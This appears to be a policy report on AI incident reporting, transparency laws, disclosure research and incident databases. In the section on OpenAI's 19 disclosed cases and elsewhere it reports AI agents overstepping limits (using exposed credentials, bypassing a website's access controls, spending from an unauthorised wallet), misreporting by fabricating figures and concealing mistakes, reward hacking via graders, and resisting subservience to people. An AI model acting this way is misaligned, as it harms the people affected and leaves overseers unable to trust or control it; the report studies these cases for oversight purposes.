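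The difficulty is choosing what to measure. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much faster research is going, since programming may not be the bottleneck. More useful figures would include how long the company takes to get from one model to the next, how much of its computing power goes to experiments that AI agents designed, and how often a person reviews the results. A developer can publish at least one such number, as Anthropic did when its risk report scored an unreleased model on how well it could replace the company's researchers. Competitors would also want these figures, which is a reason to send the more detailed ones only to governments.

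### Promises across borders

A government may need evidence about a model that a foreign company built and tested under foreign law. The EU had this problem with Mythos. PPC Land reports that on 1 June, well over a month after the model's launch, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to it. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, countries without a frontier developer would have to rely on whatever the US government chose to tell them.

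International commitments have so far been weak. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and CSIS counts these commitments among the lightest measures it compared. It cites a compliance tracker that gave Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading developers a C or worse.

Two newer promises deal more directly with incidents. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American government had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a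 channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, which is valuable even if it never leads to regulation.

### Whether reports lead to rules

Agencies might collect reports without reading them. The Illinois law requires officials to review developers' incident reports but not the internal-use summaries. The state agency's first annual report, which can recommend changes to the law, is not due until 1 January 2029. Officials may send incident reports to legislators sooner but are not required to.

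Illinois requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. An agency with few staff could use software to compare a developer's claims from one model to the next and flag changes for a specialist to read. Singer and colleagues also treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California still has to make, though they concede that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

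A more basic weakness is that compute thresholds can cover safe models and miss dangerous ones. CSIS notes that models trained with 10^26 operations may turn out to be safe as the frontier advances, while more efficient training could give smaller models dangerous abilities. Mythos alarmed the White House, but it was not among the three models that Epoch AI placed above the threshold a month later. Either Anthropic trained it with less computing power than the threshold, or outsiders could not tell how much it had used.

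SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and require further legislation. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report such cases to the legislature, which could then have extended the law to those companies, but the final bill dropped this requirement. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model itself, without new legislation.

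Compute still has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide who has to report, and tested abilities to decide who has to do more. The June 2026 order provides for testing abilities, but it depends on developers volunteering.

The most serious objection is that governments can collect evidence instead of acting on it. A reporting law lets politicians show they have done something, and companies find it easier to accept than a safety standard. The history of the state bills gives this worry some support. According to CSIS, the more demanding proposals failed while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement. A 2025 index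 by the Future of Life Institute, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

Singer and colleagues reply that more legislation should follow SB 53 and that its results can inform federal law. Illinois offers some evidence for this view. Less than a year after California acted, Illinois adopted a similar law and added the compulsory audits that California had dropped, so a modest first law did not prevent a stronger one. But there is no sign that companies' reports under SB 53 persuaded Illinois to add the audits, since legislators had wanted outside checks before any of those reports existed.

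A legislature could guard against endless study by deciding in advance what a finding will trigger. For example, a law could make identity checks compulsory within 30 days of government testers confirming that a model can take over a water plant, unless the legislature votes otherwise. The EU already does something similar. As soon as the AI Office designates a model, it comes under the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. Under the June 2026 order, by contrast, crossing the cyber threshold triggers only an invitation to share the model with the government.

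## Reporting to let the public judge developers

A frontier model can harm people who have never used it. If a model takes over the controls of a water plant, the people who drink the water had no say in whether the developer trained the model or how carefully it was tested. According to the right-to-know argument, people are entitled to know about a risk that someone else chose for them. A patient who hears the dangers of an operation can refuse it, but developers don't ask for the public's consent before training a model, so they should at least inform the public of the risks. On this view, a developer should disclose a serious risk even if disclosure changes nothing, just as a doctor should tell a patient about an incurable illness.

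A more practical argument is that publicity can work even where regulators are weak or too close to the companies they supervise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws wouldn't cover events like the hijacking of the German wiki. Merken and Scarcella put the maximum fine under California's law at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. A damaging news story could easily cost more. Publicity also helps regulators that have powers but lack information. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for inaccurate claims about its safeguards, which is easier when the claims are public and outsiders have checked them.

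### What different readers can do with a report

If a developer reveals that its coding agent sometimes deletes files when it gets stuck, users can back up their work or switch to another product. A business customer can keep the agent away from its live database and insist on prompt warnings in its contract. Journalists can ask who at the developer knew and when, then compare the answer with what the developer told its customers. Outside researchers can look for the same tendency in other developers' models.

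Investors can ask whether lawsuits are likely and press the board for changes. American law already requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Voters can press their representatives for a stronger law. Merken and Scarcella describe one federal bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

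### When disclosure changes behaviour

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 disclosure policies, including corporate accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. They explain the successes with an "action cycle", in which people understand the information and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it notices and changes its behaviour to win them back. The Transparency Policy Project, which the three direct, adds that the information has to become part of everyday decisions. A nutrition label can do this because shoppers see it while choosing what to buy.

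The cycle can easily break. Suppose 20% of a developer's customers see a report, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those leave. The developer loses 2% of its customers and may not notice if its sales are growing quickly.

Cancelling a subscription also does little good when the risk is a catastrophe, because the model can still harm people who have stopped using it. Pressure on the company over such risks has to come from people with other kinds of influence, such as journalists, investors and voters.

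### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants a card with a letter grade after each hygiene inspection: A for 90 or more points out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Some cities made restaurants display the card in the window, while others let the owner choose.

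*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants' inspection scores, revenue and related hospital admissions before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Compulsory cards raised hygiene scores by 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, and fell by 1% at C-grade restaurants. Customers had evidently noticed the grades, which gave owners a reason to improve hygiene.

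Higher scores might also mean that inspectors had become more lenient. Jin and Leslie argued against this with a third result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified.

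Ho and colleagues showed that the finding does not hold up. They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added the illness reports that California requires from doctors and laboratories. The longer series revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which hit Southern California before grading began and seems to have come mainly from a single egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found much the same apparent effect.

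Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still found a clear fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant fall relative to the rest of Southern California. The second comparison is more informative because the outbreak was in Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. The Los Angeles case is therefore good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade, but weak evidence that grading prevented illness. Without the hospital result, it is also harder to rule out lenient grading by inspectors.

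### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also published figures for individual surgeons and adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon knows more about her patients than the state's statisticians do. Suppose the adjustment treats two diabetic patients as equally risky, but the surgeon can see that one has a 2% chance of dying and the other 10%. If she operates only on the first, she improves her record without becoming a better surgeon.

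Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened in *Is More Information Better?* They compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere, using records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, but surgeons can usually choose whom to give a bypass. If bypass patients became healthier while heart attack patients did not, surgeons were probably choosing healthier patients.

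The data showed that bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients did not. The chance that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

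Because of the report cards, more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably offered better care. But overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the policy did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* that poorly rated surgeons in Pennsylvania lost business, although highly rated ones gained none. Some surgeons seem to have protected their ratings by avoiding patients who were hard to treat. An AI developer under similar pressure could skip the safety test it is most likely to do badly on, so a public score should also account for the tests a developer chose not to run.

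### How much AI developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind each company's flagship model, the model's abilities and risks, and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and collected the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was 41 out of 100.

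| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), those two companies shared nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index are in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

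Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged around five times as many points as the others on the indicators about how a model is built, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. One likely reason is that business customers ask questions before they sign a contract, which few consumers can do.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since then is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and added new companies in 2025. But some of it is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The index measures openness rather than safety, so IBM's score doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's. Most companies publish some test results on risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

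The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, looks more directly at safety. The institute gathers each company's published policies and surveys the companies. Using evidence up to October 2025, it found no framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had committed to telling the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. The institute found no similar commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

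The survey answers are harder to assess. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had held a live emergency drill in the past year. OpenAI described withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. These answers are useful, but an index that relies on them partly rewards companies for completing the survey.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI began regularly publishing cases of agent misbehaviour only after outsiders had exposed one. When researchers and Reuters revealed the hijacking of the German wiki in September 2026, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI also admitted its disclosure practices "need to expand", CTech reported.

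Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour, along with six cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them. While training an unreleased version of its Astra model, OpenAI found 27 instances in which the model left notes telling itself not to be subservient to people. Another model wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes. A third model used exposed credentials without permission to look for earnings figures for a California county, and made figures up when it still couldn't find the real ones.

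By 16 October the total had reached 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the incidents dated from May or June and that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. In one case that OpenAI rated "critical", a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something in June from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI discovered this in September.

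The cases gave outside experts evidence they could use to check their explanations. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had argued in an essay on the Hugging Face breach that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, had probably rewarded cheating. The hospital case fits that explanation, since the grader marked some of the model's responses as correct and did not consistently flag what the model had done. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring.

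Johnston responded to the plan for a framework by saying that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that lawmakers should expand the existing laws. His view gained support on 9 September, when Fortune (2026) reported evidence that OpenAI's agents had reached more websites than the company had described in detail. The agents had requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their queries and one user's access key in a public log.

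The action cycle worked in one respect, because public exposure led OpenAI to disclose more. It is less clear that publicity made the agents safer, since OpenAI attributes its technical fixes to the incidents themselves and might have made them without the publicity.

### Unread reports, unfair comparisons and polished scores

System cards are long and technical, and few members of the public will read one. But analysts and journalists can read them and pass on what matters, as they do with company accounts. This works only if developers publish enough for specialists to check, and Wan and colleagues found that they often did not.

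The way safety information is presented also affects how people respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant hygiene scores in San Francisco, found that showing the scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second warning. An AI developer could likewise show a short warning when a business is about to give an agent access to its live database.

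Another objection is that openness can attract more criticism than silence. Imagine two developers that each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One searches its records thoroughly, finds 15 and publishes them all. The other barely looks, finds two and publishes neither. Anyone who only counts published cases will wrongly conclude that the first developer is more dangerous.

Developers who disclose problems can get a mixed reaction. When OpenAI gave a detailed account of pausing a model's internal use to build new safeguards, thezvi praised both the pause and the disclosure, but also called the behaviour that prompted the pause the most classic alignment failure of all. Staying silent also has drawbacks, as OpenAI found when others exposed the wiki incident.

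It would be better to require comparable reports from every developer, including how thoroughly each one searched for safety problems. Los Angeles County inspected every restaurant, so customers could be suspicious of one that didn't display its grade card. Even where display was optional, revenue rose by 3.3% at A-grade restaurants. Nobody inspects every AI developer in this way, so the public can learn very little from a company's silence.

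Companies may also focus on whatever raises their score. Leslie similarly warned in a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that health insurers, if graded, might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria did not suit them. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, which partly reflects the effort they put in.

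Companies' efforts to raise their scores are welcome when the index rewards something useful. For the 2024 index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. However, they may neglect whatever the index leaves out. Changing the indicators regularly makes such neglect harder, but it also makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

### What a non-specialist needs

A page or two in plain language would be enough for most people. It should begin with the main risks: what could go wrong, who could get hurt and how likely the developer thinks it is. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", for example, most readers would have wanted to know roughly what chance each phrase stood for. None of this requires technical details that would help an attacker.

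People also need to know whether developers have kept their promises. After the breaches, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that they were committed to preventing AI from escaping human control. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed limits it had set for itself. Developers could make their commitments easier to check by listing each one, whether they had met it, and the evidence.

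A report should also let people work out whether an incident affected them. OpenAI's account of the hospital case did not name the government website, so people who rely on such a site could not tell whether it was theirs.

Finally, the report should explain what the developer does not know, including which records it has not searched and what its monitoring could miss. OpenAI's published cases rely heavily on models' written reasoning, but the company found that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, Fortune reported. If OpenAI publishes fewer cases next year, its models may be behaving better, or the company may be finding it harder to detect misbehaviour.

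## Reporting to track harms as they emerge

A developer can report only what it knows, and much of the harm from its models happens without its knowledge. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may tell a doctor but not the developer, and a business may tell only its insurer when an AI agent ruins its accounts.

Drugs have long posed this problem. More than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which nobody had tested for safety, and in 1938 Congress began requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. But trials can miss rare side effects, so since 1962 companies have also had to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and patients can now report them too.

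Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a similar system for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Its main advantage is that it can reveal dangers nobody predicted. Tests before release look for problems somebody has thought of, whereas a patient can report a symptom no one expected. This matters even more for a general-purpose model, which may draft contracts for one customer and talk to a lonely teenager. Businesses that adapt a model can also weaken its safeguards without the original developer knowing.

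### Who should report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a hybrid system with three channels. The law would require certain organisations to report certain incidents. Other organisations and professionals could report voluntarily, and citizens, journalists and watchdogs could use a simple public channel. All reports would contain the same core information and go to a body independent of the company involved.

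Dixon and Frase use evidence from hospitals to argue for compulsory reporting. New York's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Part of the gap is probably because the voluntary system covered only death and severe or permanent harm, but this narrower definition is unlikely to explain all of a sixtyfold difference.

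Mandatory reporting still misses anyone the law does not cover. Matias and Zhang made this criticism of New York's RAISE Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (October 2026). They argue that the risk from an agent depends on how independently it acts, where it runs and which tools it can use, none of which the law's compute threshold measures.

Open models are another gap in reporting because anyone can download one and run it privately, leaving its developer no logs to search. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026, in which a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, used publicly available models to adapt its strategy on each new device. If criminals released such a worm, its victims would probably notice before the model's developer did. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies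 that build agents and the businesses that use them.

The RAISE Act lets members of the public use the same reporting mechanism as developers, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the mechanism accepts only "critical safety incidents". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the law's scope as catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. A shop whose AI agent erased its customer records probably could not report the incident.

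### What the databases collect

Most of the public record of AI harm comes from the news. Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, where editors review it and group reports about the same event under one incident number. The database held 547 incidents in September 2023. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The date an incident enters the database is a poor guide to when the harm happened. The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest from June 2021. About a tenth of the batch came from Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

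The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could cause harm) and unrelated events. The models also write summaries and try to merge duplicates.

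In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,000 entries, but many describe no harm. One hazard listed that week was a television interview in which Anthropic's chief executive warned about AI taking over the internet. The monitor's hazard category is therefore much looser than Wei and Heim's definition, which requires a dangerous condition in an actual system.

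Duplicates inflate the total further. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

People can agree that an incident happened but disagree about how severe it was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. As a check, two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models did at least as well as the experts, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents is a small sample.

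Some harms rarely reach the news. Slow ones, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that a journalist can report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases, and none included a child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

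Collecting reports directly from users helps, but it also misses cases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for signs of AI systems scheming against their users. It probably missed many, since professional programmers may be unable to share confidential transcripts and less technical users may not realise that something unusual has happened. Reports are even less likely to cover safeguards that worked. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, notes that people seldom report these successes.

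### What a rising count means

Using figures from the AI Incident Database, Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that incident reports rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024. But the OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure shows whether AI became more dangerous, because the number of reports depends on how often each use causes harm, how much people use AI, and what share of harmful events anyone reports.

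The following invented numbers show how misleading a count can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 400 |
| Share of events reported | 5% | 10% |
| True events | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Events per 1,000 uses | 4 | 1.33 |

Reports have doubled from 200 to 400, but only because the share of events that people report has risen from 5% to 10%. The true number of events is still 4,000. Because use has tripled, the rate of harm per use has fallen by two thirds.

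Incident reports can also hide a rise in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, suggests that journalists may be losing interest in incidents as AI becomes routine. If the share of incidents reported had fallen from 5% to 2.5% while reports stayed at 200, the true number would have doubled from 4,000 to 8,000.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this kind of calculation with real figures. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%.

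These estimates are rough because they rely on figures that OpenAI published about its own users, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to other companies' chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. Still, counting news stories could not have come close to an answer, since the OECD monitor had yielded only three cases. The example also shows that tracking harm among users can depend on data that only developers hold.

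California's self-driving cars allow a better test of news-based counts, because companies testing them must report every collision and the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's monthly collision figures with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The state recorded collisions in every month, but the database had no incidents in more than half of the months.

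Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven between late 2020 and late 2024. The number of incidents stayed flat, while the rate per million miles seemed to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. They could check for a decline in the rate only because they had mileage data.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many cases are missing from both. Suppose a consumer hotline records 60 cases in which agents made unauthorised payments, and a group of banks records 50. Fifteen cases appear on both lists, so the two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different cases.

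The banks found 15 of the hotline's 60 cases, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all cases, their 50 cases imply a total of 200. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list sizes divided by the overlap (60 × 50 / 15 = 200). About 105 cases would then be missing from both lists.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. Both lists must also cover the same kind of event, and someone has to match the cases between them correctly.

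Databases that rely on the media break the independence assumption because they draw on the same news coverage. Suppose the true total is still 200, but this shared coverage means the two lists have 30 cases in common. The formula now gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Since the lists contain 80 different cases, the estimate implies that only 20 are missing, when the real number is 120.

Estimating unrecorded cases by comparing two lists can be unreliable when the lists share sources. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, abandoned a plan to estimate missing accidents by comparing its records with two global lists, because it had already copied records from both. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) notes that its estimate of unrecorded deaths is probably too low if media reports echo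 other sources. For AI, comparing bank or hospital records with user complaints would be more reliable than comparing two news databases, although the most dramatic cases would still be more likely to appear in both lists.

Aviation also shows how complete reporting can become. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems captured 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted.

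Extra reporting channels therefore reveal new cases and add details about known ones. AI incident reporting is unlikely to reach 91% soon, because a bird strike usually leaves a dent or a dead bird, while someone rejected by a biased hiring system may never know that AI was involved.

### Catastrophes, causes and noise

Past harms may be a poor guide to the disasters that worry people most. If a certain kind of AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Models also change quickly, and last year's incidents may involve abilities that the newest models have surpassed.

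Smaller incidents precede some disasters, which is a good reason to collect reports of near misses. For example, an agent that breaks into a company to find test answers is a useful warning about agents that might do worse. But near misses won't give warning of every danger. The first person to make a biological weapon with a model's help might do so without any minor incidents beforehand, so the warning would have to come from tests before release.

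The cause of a harm can be hard to establish even after the harm has happened. In one case in the AI Incident Database, a patient had a stroke during sinus surgery in which the surgeon used an AI-enabled navigation system. The system may have contributed, but so may the surgeon's decisions or the patient's health. When a harm involves an AI agent, the fault could lie with the model, the software around it or the business that gave it too much access.

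A report can be useful before anyone knows what caused the harm. If several hospitals report strokes in operations that used the same navigation system, investigators can compare the stroke rate with that of similar operations done without it and ask the manufacturer for its logs. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for the causes of plane crashes and other transport accidents.

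Open reporting channels also attract mistakes, jokes and complaints about slow service. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with minor reports. They would start by requiring reports of a few severe, clearly defined events and make reporting voluntary for less serious ones.

Software can help staff sort public reports. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are serious, and a filter flags 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the rest. Staff would read 585 reports (90 serious and 495 others) instead of 10,000, but they would miss ten serious ones. Checking a random sample of the rejected reports would let them estimate how many serious reports they were missing.

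### Definitions, usage figures and follow-up

Reports from different channels are hard to combine unless everyone counts the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. For example, how many small businesses that give an agent access to their bank account lose money each year to a payment they did not authorise? An insurer, a bank and a developer could all count cases that fit this question, whereas each might count different things as "AI incidents in finance".

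Answering the same question requires a usage figure that is missing, the number of small businesses that have given agents such access. Developers could publish figures like this by type of use without identifying customers. OpenAI's figures on self-harm conversations made an estimate possible, but Google had released no equivalent for Gemini by May 2026. For open models, the figures would have to come from surveys or the companies that host the models. Surveys are also better than incident reports for harms that are very common or too private for most people to report.

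Someone then has to act on the reports. In 2001, New York used its hospital data to write new procedures for preventing operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. These errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but the numbers are too small to show that the procedures worked.

Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of AI harms through existing agencies where possible, so the FDA, for example, would handle those about a faulty medical device. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes a voluntary national hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that could analyse cases but not punish companies. The hub would complement agency reporting because it could spot the same failure in a hospital and a bank, when neither sector's regulator would see both cases.

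Companies have contributed little so far. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to share their own records, but he writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that eight years later this has not happened as he hoped. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have working systems and political support for handling them. That would be a practical way to start tracking break-ins by AI agents, but it would miss other harms, such as those to people who follow a chatbot's bad medical advice.

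## Whether the fear of blame reduces testing and reporting

A candid report about a failure helps other developers prevent similar ones, but it also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor prove who was responsible. For example, a rival's safety engineers could learn from the warning signs that some OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face breach, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could also use them as evidence, because negligence cases often depend on whether a company knew about a danger and failed to take reasonable care.

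If a company fears blame, its lawyers may advise it to report as little as the law allows. Much earlier, the same fear can discourage an engineer from putting a worry in writing or a manager from paying for a test that might go badly. Outsiders are unlikely to notice this, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results to ask for.

Few reporting systems in other industries pursue both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim explain that a regulator that wants companies to volunteer their mistakes has to reassure them that it won't fine them for doing so, but it needs to be able to fine them to hold them to account. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, and agencies with no power to punish usually run the ones meant for learning. They suggest that AI may also need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing information and another in which citizens' reports can lead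 to an audit.

For the claim that dual-purpose systems are rare, Wei and Heim rely on two works from 2005 and 2010. This evidence shows how other industries have designed their systems, but not how much information goes unreported for fear of blame. The evidence about individuals is more direct. Fear of reprisals or a damaged reputation is one of the main reasons people do not report, and it persists even when reports are anonymous. A company may react differently because it can weigh the legal risk of a report against the benefits.

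### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed how a duty to disclose affects what companies learn about their products' risks in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). If a company already knows that its product is dangerous, customers are better off when it has to tell them. But a company has more reason to test its product if it can withhold bad results, so a duty to disclose can leave everyone knowing less.

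A similar simple model shows when this happens. Suppose a test costs a developer *c* and finds a danger with probability *p*. If the test shows that the AI model is safe, the developer gains *g*, perhaps because cautious businesses sign up. If the test finds a danger that the developer has to disclose, the developer loses *L* in fines, lawsuits and lost sales.

A developer that may keep bad results secret tests when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *c*. A developer that must disclose them tests only when (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* is greater than *c*. Let *p* be 0.2, *g* be 2 and *c* be 1:

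| Rule | Expected benefit before the cost of the test | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad results may stay secret | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | Yes |
| Developer must disclose, *L* = 10 | 1.6 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 | No |
| Developer must disclose, *L* = 2 | 1.6 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | Yes |

With these numbers, a developer with a duty to disclose tests only if *L* is below 3, which is the economic argument for a safe harbour. The developer also tests if it can keep the result secret, but in one case out of five it finds a danger and tells nobody. It might fix the problem, but its customers and competitors would learn nothing. If the law reduces *L* to 2, the developer runs the test and the public learns the result.

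Raising *g* can also achieve this, without reducing the penalty. If business customers insisted on seeing safety results, *g* might rise to 4. The expected benefit would then be 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, and the developer would test even with *L* at 10. A government could have a similar effect by buying only models whose developers had tested them.

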